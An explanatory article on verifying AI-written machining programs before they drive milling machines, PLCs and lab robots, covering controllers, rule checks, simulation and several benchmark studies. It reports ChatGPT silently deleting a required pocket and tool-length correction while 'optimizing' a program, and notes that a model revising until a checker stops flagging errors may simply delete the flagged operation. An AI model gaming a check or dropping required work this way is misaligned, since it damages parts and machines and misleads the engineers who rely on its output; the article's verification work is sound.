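# Checking AI outputs before they drive manufacturing machines

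## How does an AI output become the movement of a machine?

Milling machines, packaging lines and laboratory robots run machine programs, which are written instructions that a computer on the machine, called the controller, turns into signals to motors and valves. Engineers have long written these programs by hand or generated them with conventional software. Artificial intelligence systems, mostly large language models like those behind chatbots, can now write or alter them too. Verifying such an output means establishing, before anything moves, that the program will do its job without doing anything forbidden. The method depends on where in the production process the AI was used, and on which software and people handle its output before it reaches a motor.

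### From drawing to metal

Suppose a designer uses computer-aided design (CAD) software to draw a small aluminium plate with a straight slot 60 mm long, 10 mm wide and 2 mm deep. The design file describes the finished shape but usually not how to make it. A programmer opens the file in computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software and decides which side of the block faces the cutter, which tools to use and in what order, how fast they turn and advance, and how deep each pass goes. The CAM software uses these choices to compute the toolpath, the route that the cutter follows. *MillBill* (2026), a preprint on an AI machining agent from a group at Lomonosov Moscow State University and elsewhere, points out that this work requires two kinds of competence. Choosing operations and tools takes machining experience. The rest is geometry, where an error of a fraction of a millimetre cuts into the part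 or leaves material behind.

The toolpath is not yet specific to any machine. A translation program called a post-processor converts it into G-code, line-by-line instructions for where and how fast milling machines, lathes and 3D printers should move. G-code has many dialects, so a program that runs on one controller may fail, or produce different movements, on another. In Industriemagazin's *KI in der CNC-Fertigung*, Rinje Brandis, who heads the European software business of the machine-tool maker DMG MORI, says the company began investing more in its own post-processors ten to twelve years ago because other suppliers' products did not always meet its standard. Ideally, the G-code is then simulated on a computer model of the machine, tool, workpiece and fixtures. Next, someone transfers it to the machine over a network or on a storage device. If the controller has too little memory for a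 long program, a separate computer can send the program one block at a time.

For the slot, the program might read:

```
G21 G90 G54
T1 M6
S8000 M3
G0 X15 Y20
G43 H1 Z5
G1 Z-2 F150
G1 X65 F600
G0 Z50
M5
M2
```

The first line selects millimetres, absolute coordinates and a coordinate system whose origin the operator has set at a top corner of the plate. The next two load tool 1, a 10 mm cutter, and start the spindle. G0 is a rapid move, used to position the tool, which should not touch anything on the way. The manual of LinuxCNC, an open-source machine controller, defines it as motion to the destination at the maximum rapid rate or slower. G1 is a straight move at the feed rate given by F. The program uses it to sink the cutter 2 mm into the metal at 150 mm a minute and then to cut along the slot at 600 mm a minute. The remaining lines lift the tool, stop the spindle and end the program.

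G43 corrects for the length of the tool. Cutters differ in length, and the machine positions the spindle, so the controller needs the distance that the tool's tip sticks out. CIMCO's *Select G-Code Definitions (Expanded)* describes the stored lengths as a table on the control, from which the H number selects an entry. G43 causes no motion itself; the correction takes effect the next time the axis moves. If the line read H2 by mistake, tool 1 were 120 mm long and entry 2 held 90 mm, the controller would send the spindle 30 mm too low. The tip would move at rapid speed toward a point 25 mm below the plate's surface instead of stopping 5 mm above it. The LinuxCNC manual lists three errors for the H number: not an integer, negative, or absent from the tool table. The controller would accept H2 because it is none of these.

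The text of a program does not always determine the tool's path, either. TeachEngineering's *Reference*, a classroom sheet on G-code, warns that a rapid move (G0) traditionally runs each axis at its own top speed, so the tool may follow a dog-leg. LinuxCNC coordinates the axes so that the tool travels in a straight line. The same G0 command can therefore clear a clamp on one machine and hit it on another. Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen write in *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) that writing G-code requires knowledge of the machine, the process conditions and the state shown on the operator's display, and that even with advanced generation software, someone still has to debug the result by hand.

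The steps inside a controller are easiest to follow in open-source designs. An interpreter first reads the text. *The NIST RS274NGC Interpreter*, by Kramer, Proctor and Messina, describes one that converts G-code into calls to a set of basic machining functions. NIST, the US standards institute, placed these functions at the boundary between the software that runs a program line by line and the software that moves axes and throws switches. LinuxCNC's *MOTION(9)* describes the next step, in which a motion planner turns a list of waypoints into a smooth stream of positions within the machine's limits. Smoothing can make the tool miss the programmed points, and in one LinuxCNC mode the planner keeps up the best possible speed however large the miss. Machinekit's *Code Notes*, which document a related controller, describe the last steps. At short fixed intervals, the software computes a new target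 for each joint, corrects it for play and for errors in the screws that drive the axes, and passes it to a control loop, which also receives the actual position from an encoder.

A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that controls conveyors, presses and process plants, repeats a cycle called a scan many times a second, in which it reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs. Unlike a milling machine, it has no toolpath to draw and inspect. Whether a valve opens depends on the current readings and on what the program stored in earlier scans, so a fault can stay hidden for months until a particular combination of events triggers it. An automated laboratory is closer to the milling machine, since its protocol is usually a finite list of steps, such as drawing liquid from one well, dispensing it into another, heating and shaking. A robot arm can hit a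 misplaced plate, just as a cutter can hit a clamp. But a wrong reagent or volume causes no collision, and the machine may finish the run without any sign of trouble.

### Where AI enters the chain

The most ambitious AI systems write the whole program. GLLM, which Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert presented in 2025, produces G-code from a task description in plain language. According to Yeonseok Lee's *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026), it uses a fine-tuned model with three billion parameters, retrieves reference material to handle differences between G-code dialects, and corrects its own drafts in a loop. One measure used in that loop is the Hausdorff distance between the drafted path and a safe one, which is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other.

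*MillBill* tested much larger general-purpose models in a similar way. Each model received design files for a part and its block of raw material, along with the tool list and the machine's limits, and had to return G-code. It could write and run its own geometry software to do this. Over 100 parts from a public library, the agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra left an average of 94.3% of the target surface within 0.1 mm of the design and cut too deep on 1.5% of it. The agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 83.0% and 4.8%. The typical faults were wrong coordinates after the part had to be turned on its side, wrong tool offsets, and deburring passes that cut into the part. These are strong results for programs written from scratch, but they are a poor guide to how many parts a customer would accept, because one gouge in the wrong place ruins an otherwise perfect part. The tests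 were also run only in simulation, which did not model clamps, tool bending or wear.

This is still research, and commercial products mostly use AI for smaller tasks within the existing chain. Brandis sees two practical uses so far: chatbots that answer questions from manuals and service tickets, and program fragments or suggested machining sequences for simple prismatic parts, meaning blocks with flat faces, pockets and holes. He thinks combined turning and milling is still a long way off. He knows of no solid figures on time saved, and many customers don't have the new functions because their licences exclude them. His firm sells CAM software and post-processors, so he has a commercial interest, but that gives him little reason to understate what his products can do.

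Vendors now compete to automate the choice of tools and parameters. ENCY Software released a beta version of a CAM agent in September 2026. According to the company's *ENCY 3.0 Is Here. Engineered for the Fast Lane*, the agent selects tools and cutting conditions, creates operations and starts toolpath calculations on request. Limitless Labs offers a similar agent that works within established CAM programs, and the company reports pilot projects with Cadillac, Blue Origin and Sandvik. The trade article *Limitless Labs Raises $20 Million in Series A Funding for Agentic CAD* is critical of such agents. It counts around fifty CAD/CAM automation startups that promise much the same thing, and asks where their training data come from.

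AI also works on programs that already exist. In a press release, Datanomix (2026) advertises a tool that finds errors in G-code files and annotates them for training operators. A second Datanomix product reads spindle load, vibration and tool wear during cutting and alerts someone when the process drifts. Of these products, it comes closest to AI acting during a run, but the company does not claim that the AI commands the machine.

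The evidence for factory control is less direct. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports a survey by the security firm RunSafe in which 83% of respondents had put AI-generated code into production systems, some of them in industrial plants. Embedded software covers far more than PLC programs, and RunSafe has a commercial interest in the risks of such code, but the figure does show that AI-written code has reached devices that act on the physical world. Product announcements also leave out machinists who ask a general chatbot for a program and load the answer into a machine.

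### Why a language model needs a different check from a post-processor

Post-processors are deterministic, so the same toolpath with the same settings yields the same G-code every time, and any faults repeat. *MillBill* reports that the generic post-processor of FreeCAD, an open-source design program, wrote some canned cycles (ready-made sequences for drilling and similar jobs) in an unsafe form, and describes an added step that rewrites them. Once an engineer has found such a fault, one correction removes it from every later program. It therefore makes sense to test a post-processor thoroughly for each machine, test it again after each change, and otherwise concentrate on checking its input.

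Each new program written by a language model needs its own check. The model normally samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce two different programs. Switching off sampling does not help much, because a reworded request or a slightly different part can still produce an error that no earlier output contained. Past success only helps estimate the fault rate. If a model has written 100 programs without a fault, its true fault rate could still be almost 3% at 95% confidence, and even that estimate assumes that the next job resembles the earlier ones.

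One response is to stop relying on the model for geometry. In *MillBill*, the language model chooses operations, tools and cutting parameters, conventional algorithms compute the toolpaths, and the post-processor writes the G-code. When Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, wrote its own programs, it produced nothing that could be scored for 18 of the 100 parts. On the rest, it left 7.9% of the surface within tolerance, compared with 10.6% for an uncut block. The same model reached 97.4% when used in *MillBill*.

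But a standard plan using the same algorithms reached 97.0% without the language model, so nearly all the accuracy came from the conventional software. The lead over GPT-6 Astra is also less clear than it looks, since *MillBill* could revise each plan after simulation while the GPT-6 Astra agent received no feedback on its programs. *MillBill* reached 95.6% after a single build, and at a tolerance of 0.05 mm GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead. The experiment does support dividing the work between the model and conventional software. If the model supplies only a tool number and a cutting depth, a checker (a program or model that accepts or rejects an output before execution) has much less to examine than if the model supplies several thousand lines of coordinates.

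### Errors that nobody can undo

A software company can often undo a faulty update by restoring the previous version, but restoring earlier G-code does not replace metal that a machine has cut from a part. According to *MillBill*, "A gouge cannot be repaired", while another pass can remove excess material. Likewise, nobody can unmix two reagents or recover a patient sample that a robot has used up. Some software errors are permanent too, such as deleting an archive, but backups and test systems limit the harm from most of them.

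With AI coding tools, the model usually runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. For a manufacturing machine, that loop therefore has to take place in simulation. On the real machine, a tool moving at a rapid rate of 30 metres a minute crosses a 5 mm gap in a hundredth of a second, too fast for an operator to reach the stop button.

### Where someone or something can stop an output

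| Point on the chain | What there is to examine | What can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's answer | A plan, parameters, an edit or a full program | Limits on what the AI may write; a checker |
| The finished program | The exact G-code, PLC code or protocol | Rule checks, simulation, formal proof |
| Release | The program and the results of the checks | A person who withholds approval |
| Loading | The program together with this machine's tool table and offsets | The controller's error checks; a comparison with the actual setup |
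| First run | Slow or step-by-step motion | The operator, during the prove-out (the supervised first run) |
| Production | Positions, loads and sensor readings | Travel limits, runtime monitors, interlocks |

Until the program is loaded, stopping only causes a delay. After that the machine is moving, and some protections act only once something has gone wrong. The motion controller that NIST developed has software limits on travel, connections for limit switches and a maximum following error, which is the permitted gap between where an axis should be and where it is. In a collision, that gap grows because the tool has already hit something solid. Runtime monitors, which track the machine's state and block actions that break a rule, can act earlier if they have the right measurements. Interlocks work separately from the machine program and prevent motion or power under a dangerous condition,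 such as an open door.

An AI that issued commands one at a time during a run would skip the steps in the middle of the table. There would be no finished program to simulate or approve, so a checker would have to judge each command before the machine acted on it.

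## What must be true of an output before it is safe to execute?

A checker has to look for something, whether it judges a finished program or one command at a time. For a machine program, "safe to execute" covers six conditions:

1. The program is well formed.
2. It stays within the machine's limits.
3. It is safe in the machine's present state.
4. It makes the specified part, or carries out the specified process.
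5. The physical process (forces, heat, chemistry) stays within bounds.
6. The program that runs is the one that the checker examined.

Testing them takes different kinds of information, and a program can meet most of them and still break a tool or ruin a part.

### What each condition requires

A program is well formed if the controller can read every line of it. A checker can test this with only the program's text and the rules of the controller's G-code dialect. The strongest models now rarely fail this test. In the *MillBill* benchmark, the simulator could score programs from the Claude Opus 5.5 agent for all 100 parts and from the GPT-6 Astra agent for 99. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B had 18 failures, caused by errors such as incorrect arcs and drilling cycles.

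The machine's limits include how far each axis can travel, how fast the spindle can turn and how much power it has. *MillBill* assumes a maximum of 12,000 revolutions a minute, a feed of 10,000 mm a minute and 11 kW, and adjusts plans that exceed them, but it does not check travel. Six of the 100 parts are longer than the longest axis of a typical three-axis machine can travel, which is about 600 mm; the largest part measures 1,840 mm. A typical machine probably couldn't have run the programs for those six parts, even though *MillBill* left 98.8% of their surface within tolerance, which is better than its overall average.

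Whether a program is safe to run in the machine's present state depends on things the program text does not contain, such as clamp positions and tool table entries. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* warns that G-code with correct syntax and geometry can still cause a collision after someone updates a fixture or switches to a block of a different size. Suppose the previous job used a plate 10 mm thinner than the current one, and the operator has not reset the origin. The slot program from the previous section would send the tool at rapid speed to 5 mm above the old surface, which is 5 mm below the new one.

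A program makes the specified part if its result meets the specification, which is the written statement of what the program must do and must never do. For a milled part, the specification is usually a drawing or CAD model with tolerances, threads and surface finish. For a PLC, it describes behaviour, such as a press never closing while its guard is open. For a laboratory protocol, it includes how much of each liquid should end up in each well.

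The physical process can go wrong even when every movement is right. A cutter may follow the planned path exactly and still snap because each pass is too deep. *MillBill* uses a force formula to estimate cutting power and reduces the depth if the spindle is too weak, but it does not simulate vibration. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* covers servo lag, where an axis trails behind its command, and spindle runout, where the cutter turns slightly off-centre.

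In chemistry, safety depends more on the process than on the robot's movements. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, calls the difference between a valid command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". Its examples of the danger include the release of toxic gas and thermal runaway, in which a reaction heats itself faster than the equipment can cool it. The framework describes the laboratory as a list of numbers x for temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks of material and progress through the procedure. Each safety requirement i becomes a function cᵢ, and the laboratory is within bounds as long as every cᵢ(x) ≤ 0. For example, if a reactor must not exceed 80 °C, the function is its temperature minus 80.

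A system that is within these limits now may still exceed them a minute later. If the reactor is at 75 °C, warms by 10 °C a minute and needs a minute before cooling takes effect, it will pass 80 °C whatever anyone does. *Safe-SDL* therefore also defines a safety envelope, the smaller set of states from which the system can always be kept within the limits. A checker that approves commands one at a time should test against this envelope, because a test against the limits alone would approve the command that makes exceeding them unavoidable.

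Finally, the machine must run the exact text that was checked. If someone edits a line or loads an older version, the result of the check no longer applies.

### A program that cuts only air

Suppose someone adds 100 mm to every height in the slot program. If the machine has enough travel and nothing is in the way at that height, the tool safely traces the slot in the air and returns, leaving the plate uncut. Safety and conformity to the drawing are separate properties, so testing only one gives no assurance about the other.

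*MillBill*'s figures for untouched blocks also show why checking for gouges alone is not enough. Before any cutting, the blocks had no gouges, and on average 9.3% of the target surface was already within tolerance because some faces of a block coincide with faces of the part. A checker that measured only gouging would therefore rank an untouched block above the output of every system in the comparison, including *MillBill*, which gouged 0.54% of the surface.

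A single score that mixes safety and accuracy would let good accuracy make up for a dangerous move. *MillBill* avoids this by ranking attempts at a part first by fewest safety issues. Ties go to the attempt with the smaller gouged area, and overall accuracy counts only after that. However, the only safety issues it counts are certain faults in tapping and reaming, and rapid moves below the top of the block.

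### What a checker's verdict claims

When a program passes a check, the claim is that every run the checker's model allows from a given starting state satisfies the specification. The model describes the machine, the tool, the workpiece and their surroundings. A milling program has essentially one run from a given start, but a PLC program has a different run for every sequence of sensor readings, so testing a few runs establishes little about the rest.

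This claim is about M, and it may not hold for the real machine. The checker may contain a bug or apply an incomplete test. M may leave out something important, as *MillBill*'s toolpath checks leave out clamps and tool holders. The real state may differ from s, for example because of a wrong entry in the tool table. S may also omit something the customer needs. *MillBill* does not simulate taps or thread mills, so a program that left a hole unthreaded could get the same score as one that cut the thread.

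The wording of S can reverse a comparison between two systems. *MillBill* gouged a smaller share of the surface than the GPT-6 Astra agent (0.54% against 1.50%), and the estimated volume of its gouges was less than a tenth as large. But its deepest gouge on each part averaged 19.4 mm, against 16.2 mm for the agent. A shop that can weld and re-machine shallow damage would care about depth, while a shop that scraps every gouged part would care about how many parts had any gouge.

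Engineers can look for faults in the checker by feeding it programs with known errors and counting how many it misses. Gaps in the specification are harder to find this way. If nobody wrote down that a hole needs a thread, a program that leaves out the thread still meets the specification, and the checker will correctly pass it.

A checker can pass a program that is unsafe or wrong, which is a false acceptance, or block one that is safe and right, which is a false rejection. A single test can make both errors. Before *MillBill* decides which side of a block to machine from, it tests whether a cutter can reach the material there without its holder hitting the part. The test considers only a disk around each point, not the whole holder in every position it might take, so it can accept places where the holder would collide. It also treats each 2 mm cell of the part as being as high as its highest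 point, so it can reject reachable places next to a tall wall.

How far an operator can trust a checker's verdict also depends on how many of the programs are faulty to begin with. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 programs, 50 of them faulty, and the checker misses 10% of the faulty ones and blocks 4% of the good ones. It passes 5 faulty programs and 912 good ones, so about one accepted program in 180 is faulty. It blocks 83, of which 38 are good. If a better model produced only 5 faulty programs in 1,000, a checker with the same error rates would block about 44, roughly 40 of them good. About nine in ten blocks would then be false alarms, and people would be tempted to ignore them.

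### The Cluj-Napoca experiment

Two researchers at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca in Romania tested an AI-edited program on real metal, as they report in *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (*Machines*, 2026). They gave ChatGPT a working program for an aluminium car part, generated with the CAM package SolidCAM. They told it they had already machined three parts with the program and asked for a rewrite that would improve the quality of the product and shorten the cycle time. The researchers considered the part's design fixed, but did not mention this in their request.

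They then machined three parts with each program on a Haas VF-3 SS, a three-axis mill. ChatGPT's version gave a much smoother surface. The average roughness (Ra), the surface's average deviation from its mean line, fell from 0.68 to 0.11 µm. But ChatGPT had deleted the operation that mills a pocket, so none of the parts made with its program matched the drawing. The article also mentions four added holes. The new program lacked G43, which corrects for tool length, and G28, which returns the machine to its reference position. Staff restored G43 before cutting because without it the tool would have broken and destroyed the part.

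| Condition | ChatGPT's program |
| --- | --- |
| Well formed | Met, as far as the test shows: the Haas ran it once staff had restored G43 |
| Within the machine's limits | Apparently met: the machine ran at the new speeds of 6,500 to 7,500 revolutions a minute |
| Safe in the present state | Failed: without G43, the program ignored the lengths of the tools |
| Makes the specified part | Failed: no pocket |
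| Physical process within bounds | Partly tested: good surface finish on three parts, but no measurement of tool wear |
| Same program checked and run | Not met: the parts came from the version that staff had edited |

The last row affects how to read the results, because the roughness and cycle time come from a program that a person had repaired. ChatGPT's original program would have broken the tool without producing a surface worth measuring.

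Most of the time saving came from the deleted pocket. The cycle fell from 2 min 39 s to 1 min 45 s, and the pocket accounted for 45 of the 54 seconds saved. The time for the rest of the work fell from 114 to 105 seconds, or about 8%. The article gives the overall saving as 37%, but these times give 34%. Its abstract writes them as 2.39 and 1.45 minutes. Reading those as decimals would give 39%, so the source of the 37% is unclear.

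The drawing allowed a surface roughness of up to 3.2 µm, and the surface cut by the original program was already well within that limit. It isn't clear why the new surface was so much smoother. The researchers credit more aggressive cutting parameters, but by their figures ChatGPT raised the feed rates by 20 to 50% and the spindle speeds by only 8 to 17%. The cutter therefore advanced further with each turn, which normally makes a surface rougher. Tool wear or some other difference between the two runs may have played a part.

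The researchers had a good reason to cut metal, because a geometric simulation cannot predict surface finish, vibration or distortion from heat. But a simulation would have shown the missing pocket before the mill started.

The article suggests that ChatGPT deleted the pocket because training had taught it to save tokens, the units of text that language models produce. On this view, it took "optimize" to mean "shorten" and removed the longest block, which made up 31% of the code. But the pocket also took up 28% of the cycle time, and the prompt asked for a shorter cycle, so a model trying to save time could have deleted the same block. The article also suggests that the model may not have understood the geometry, or that its training examples favoured simpler code. One prompt to one version of ChatGPT from late 2024 or early 2025 is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.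 That would require repeated runs, on parts whose longest block of code is not a slow one, and a second version of the prompt that requires every feature to stay.

### Why a checker can miss an omission

Many simple rules apply to each line separately. For example, every coordinate must lie within the machine's travel, and every spindle speed must be below the maximum. A program that passes such rules will still pass if some or even all of its lines are deleted. A checker that only checks each line separately would therefore not have caught the missing pocket in ChatGPT's program.

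Deletions can also change what the remaining lines do, because many G-code commands stay in force until another command replaces them. CNCCookbook's *G49 G-Code [Tool Length Compensation Cancel]* explains that when length compensation is off, X, Y and Z refer to the tip of the spindle instead of the tip of the tool. If the slot program lost its G43 H1 but kept the move to Z5, and no earlier correction was still active, the controller would move the spindle tip toward a point 5 mm above the plate. The same harmless-looking Z5 would then send the tip of a 120 mm tool toward a point 115 mm below the surface.

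To catch an omission, a checker needs a rule about what must be present. It can catch some omissions from the program text alone. For example, it can require G43 with the right H number after every tool change, before the tool approaches the part, and a turning spindle before the first cut. Checking only that a command appears somewhere in the file is a weaker test. According to CNCCookbook's *Cracking the Code*, G28 moves the machine to its reference position at rapid speed, typically through an intermediate position. A program that contains G28 can therefore still hit a clamp if the route is wrong.

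No general rule can require a pocket, since many parts have none, so the checker has to compare the program with something outside it, such as the drawing or a list of required features. If the AI edited an existing program, the checker can use the original instead. In the Cluj-Napoca case, comparing the edited program with the original would have shown that nearly a third of the code was missing.

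Comparing lists of operations can produce false alarms, though, because some deletions are improvements. *MillBill*'s first plan for one part gouged 7.51% of the surface. After the language model removed the deburring operation, the second attempt had no gouges and 99.92% of the surface was within tolerance. The software had also skipped the planned milling of the part's rounded edges because it had no toolpath for that operation. A checker that required every planned operation would have rejected the second attempt.

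A model that revises its program until the checker stops reporting errors may also delete the operation that causes them, since this is often the quickest way to clear them. *MillBill* can let its model drop certain operations because it measures leftover material as well as gouges, so a deletion that leaves part of the work undone lowers the score.

### Tests with other models

Researchers at the University of Maribor in Slovenia tested whether language models can both write machining programs and find errors in them (Šket, Potočnik and colleagues, 2025, *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining*). They compared ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, on a 150 mm cube with five holes and a top face to mill flat. Each model first wrote a program for the part, then looked for errors in a program the researchers had written separately, and finally explained a researcher-written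 program line by line.

ChatGPT-3.5 never produced a fully working program. Its best attempt caused a collision, cut arcs in the wrong direction and left out parts of the milling. GPT-4o's program produced the right shape in Siemens NX, a CAM package with a simulator. The researchers describe it as ready for direct use on a compatible machine, but they did not cut the part. Elsewhere in the article, they call for expert supervision and note that controllers use different dialects.

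For the second phase, Šket and colleagues planted three errors. They removed M3, the command that starts the spindle, so that a stationary cutter would run into the metal. They replaced a cutting move (G1) with a rapid one (G0), and they set the spindle to 716,000 revolutions a minute instead of 7,160. ChatGPT-3.5 found none of these errors and replied that the code should work as expected, which is a false acceptance. GPT-4o found and corrected all three, and pointed out other lines that might cause trouble.

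Finding all three errors is weak evidence that a model works as a checker. A model that finds 37% of such errors would catch all three about one time in twenty. The errors were also of a limited kind. One broke a machine limit, and the other two would have driven the tool into the metal at rapid speed or with the spindle off. None was a missing feature, like the Cluj-Napoca pocket, or a mismatch between an otherwise correct program and the tools in the machine.

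The reference program may contain another error. The team's tool list gives every tool a cutting speed of 100 millimetres a minute, presumably a slip for metres. At 100 metres a minute, the smallest tool, a 12 mm drill, should turn at about 2,650 revolutions a minute, and the larger ones more slowly. The article lists 7,160 as the correct value. The higher speed might do no harm in a soft material, and a simulation of the part's shape would not reveal it. But a checker that treated the reference program as the specification would accept it.

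More recent work has also relied mostly on simulation. In *Comprehensive analysis of large language model capabilities in face milling operations domain*, Eniş, Soyer, Ünal Helvacıoğlu and colleagues (2026) used several styles of prompt to ask language models to interpret G-code, recommend tools and calculate cutting parameters for face milling. They compared the answers with CAM software and with simulations on a digital twin, and concluded that the models still need more input from an operator to be completely accurate. *MillBill*'s tests cover far more difficult parts than the Maribor cube, but evidence about cutting forces, heat and the state of a particular machine has improved less. The Cluj-Napoca parts were real metal, but they were made using a much older language model.

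## What do rule checks and simulation find in a machining program?

The quickest way to check a machining program is to compare its text with a list of rules, which takes a fraction of a second and needs no model of the machine. Simulation takes more work because someone first has to describe the tool, the block and the clamps, but it shows what the program would cut. GLLM, the G-code writer from the first section, relies mostly on rules. *GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) describes the rules in enough detail to work out which faults would get through.

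### GLLM's rules

GLLM checks each draft that the language model writes. If a check fails, GLLM adds the error message to the prompt and has the model write another draft. This repeats until a draft passes every check or GLLM reaches its limit on attempts.

A rule check starts by looking up every command in a list of known ones. This catches G022, a typo for the arc command G02. It doesn't catch a rapid move (G0) where the program needs a cutting move (G1), because both are on the list. The list must match the machine's dialect of G-code, or the check will block commands that the controller accepts and pass commands it doesn't support.

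Next, GLLM looks for M30, which ends a program, and flags any commands after it, since the controller would never reach them. Those commands do no damage, but if they include a needed operation, the part is left unfinished, so this rule catches one kind of omission. As described, the rule looks only for M30. It would miss stray lines after M2, which also ends a program and is used in the slot program in the first section. The rule can also reject valid programs, because some controllers expect local subroutines after the M30.

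Another rule forbids rapid moves while the tool is cutting. GLLM doesn't track where the metal is, so it infers cutting from the commands that start the spindle and the feed. In the slot program, the tool leaves the finished slot with G0 Z50, a rapid move straight up with the spindle still turning. That is normal practice, but a rule that treats the tool as cutting from the first feed move until the spindle stops would flag it. The same rule would miss a much more dangerous move, where the program uses the wrong tool length and the tool hits the plate on its rapid approach, before the first feed move. *MillBill*'s version of the rule uses the height of the block, which is a better guide to where the metal is, but it would also miss a wrong tool length because the heights in the program look right.

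For drilling, GLLM tracks the tool's position in X, Y and Z and flags sideways moves below a safe height, because a drill that moves sideways inside a hole is likely to snap. The rule makes sense only for drilling; the slot program would fail it, since milling a slot means moving sideways below the surface. Abdelaal and colleagues write that this check also ensures the machine drills only to the specified depths, but none of the four steps they list compares the drilled depth with the requested depth, so a hole drilled 40 mm deep instead of 20 mm would pass.

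### Comparing the path with the request

GLLM's last check compares the path in the program with the path the user asked for, which the same language model has extracted from the user's description and the user has confirmed on a drawing. The measure is the Hausdorff distance. For two finite sets of points A and B, it is:

```
h(A, B) = the largest, over all points a in A, of the distance
          from a to the nearest point in B

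H(A, B) = the larger of h(A, B) and h(B, A)
```

H is the largest distance from any point in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. GLLM accepts the program if H is within a chosen tolerance.

Suppose the user asks for a 50 mm square with corners at (0, 0), (50, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 50). If the program puts the corner (50, 50) at (50, 53), H is 3 mm. If it leaves out the corner (0, 50), every point in the program still matches a requested one, so the distance from program to request is zero. But the missing corner is 50 mm from the nearest point in the program, so H is 50 mm. Measuring in both directions can therefore catch omissions, such as the missing pocket in the Cluj-Napoca part.

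However, the algorithm as printed extracts only X and Y coordinates. Suppose the user wants the square cut 5 mm deep and the program cuts it 50 mm deep. The X and Y coordinates of all four corners are still correct, so H is zero and GLLM reports a match. GLLM's own plot is two-dimensional, but the user can download the program and open it in CAMotics, an open-source 3D simulator, where the error should be obvious. The user would have to do this after the automatic checks had already passed the program.

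A program that visits the corners in the wrong order can also score zero. Suppose it visits (0, 0), (50, 50), (50, 0), (0, 50) and then (0, 0) again. The tool cuts two sides of the square and both diagonals, which would ruin the part. The algorithm removes duplicate points and compares the remaining sets, so if the software uses only the corners, H is zero because they match the requested ones. If it also fills in points along each line, H is 25 mm, because the diagonals cross at the centre, 25 mm from the nearest side. No step for filling in points appears in the printed algorithm.

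Arcs also cause problems for an algorithm that reads only X and Y. A program can cut a full circle with one command that starts and ends at the same point and gives the centre through two other values, I and J. The algorithm registers only that point, whatever the circle's radius.

A better comparison would include depth and the points along each move. It would also have to separate cutting from travel, or the final lift to Z50 would count as a large error. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (2025) does something similar for 3D printing. It models each printed line as a cuboid and compares programs using the resulting point clouds. In one case, it compared programs made before and after the software MeshLab repaired a defective design file. The repair had filled in every hole the designer had intended.

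The Hausdorff distance ignores direction, even with points along each line. The distance between a square cut clockwise and the same square cut anticlockwise is zero, although direction affects how the cutter's teeth enter the metal and therefore the surface finish. The Fréchet distance, a related measure, accounts for the order of points along each path.

GLLM also changes programs after they pass its checks. A final step inserts the user's spindle speed and feed rate. If a task contains several shapes, such as a pocket with two islands, GLLM generates and checks the code for each shape separately, then merges the pieces. Abdelaal and colleagues describe no further automatic check of the merged program, which could drag the tool from one shape to the next without lifting it even if each piece is correct.

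### What GLLM's scores measured

Abdelaal and colleagues tested four language models, GPT-3.5, Zephyr, CodeLlama and their own fine-tuned version of StarCoder, on six tasks and averaged the results over five runs. The tasks were milling a square, a hexagon, an irregular shape, a circle and a pocket with two islands, and drilling a grid of holes. With free-form prompts, CodeLlama and StarCoder succeeded about 80% of the time. When GLLM first sorted the request into a fixed list of parameters, both reached 100%. Giving the models reference documents along with free-form prompts made all four perform worse.

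A program counted as a "success" if it passed GLLM's own tests, so any false acceptance also counted as a success. A square cut at ten times the requested depth could have raised the score. The reported evaluation did not include cutting metal. Five successes in five runs are also compatible with a true failure rate on those tests of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. For all six tasks together, 30 successes in 30 runs lower that limit to just under 10%.

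These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can write. A better model would make fewer of the errors that GLLM's checks miss, but GLLM would be no more likely to catch the ones that remained.

### How a machine simulation works

A simulator starts with models of the block, the tool and the finished part. A full machine simulation adds the tool holder, the clamps, the table and the machine's moving parts. The software then reads the G-code line by line and works out where the tool goes. For each move, it computes the swept volume, which is all the space that the tool occupies at some moment during the move. Sullivan, Erdim and colleagues (2012), in *High Accuracy NC Milling Simulation Using Composite Adaptively Sampled Distance Fields*, describe the cut itself as a subtraction:

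```
removed material = the part of the workpiece inside the swept volume
new workpiece    = old workpiece − swept volume
```

In the slot program, a 10 mm cutter sinks 2 mm into the plate and travels 50 mm, from X15 to X65. The two moves cut a slot 60 mm long with rounded ends and remove about 1,160 mm³ of aluminium. If the program contained Z-20 instead of Z-2, every command would still be valid, but the simulated slot would be ten times as deep as intended.

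The subtraction takes a lot of computation in long programs. A toolpath for a mould can contain about a million moves, according to Sullivan and colleagues. An exact solid model has to store every new edge and face, so it slows down as the cuts accumulate. Many simulators instead divide the workpiece into small cells or columns, which makes the calculation easier but limits the detail. Smaller cells show more detail but take more memory and time.

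A simulation can miss an entire feature if its grid points are too far apart. *CNCGEN* (2026), a system that learns to plan machining from part models, labels its training examples using a grid of points 4 mm apart. A slot 2 mm deep can fall between two layers of such a grid, and the simulated block then looks the same before and after the cut. This spacing may be good enough for training, but it is too coarse to check a tolerance of 0.1 mm.

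*MillBill* stores a list of the cutter's moves instead of cells. It checks whether material remains at a point by testing whether any move removed it. A move removes a point if, at some moment, the point is within the cutter's radius of its axis and at or above the cutting edge. For each of 600,000 places on the surface of the finished part, *MillBill* tests points 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 mm outward and inward. The program has left too much metal at a place if all the outward points are still metal, and has cut too deep if all the inward points are air.

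This method is much finer than a 4 mm grid, but it still tests only a sample of points. It tests ten points per square millimetre on a part with 600 cm² of surface, but fewer than one on a part with a square metre. It could miss a very narrow scratch that lies between the points. A formal proof would have to cover every point of the path.

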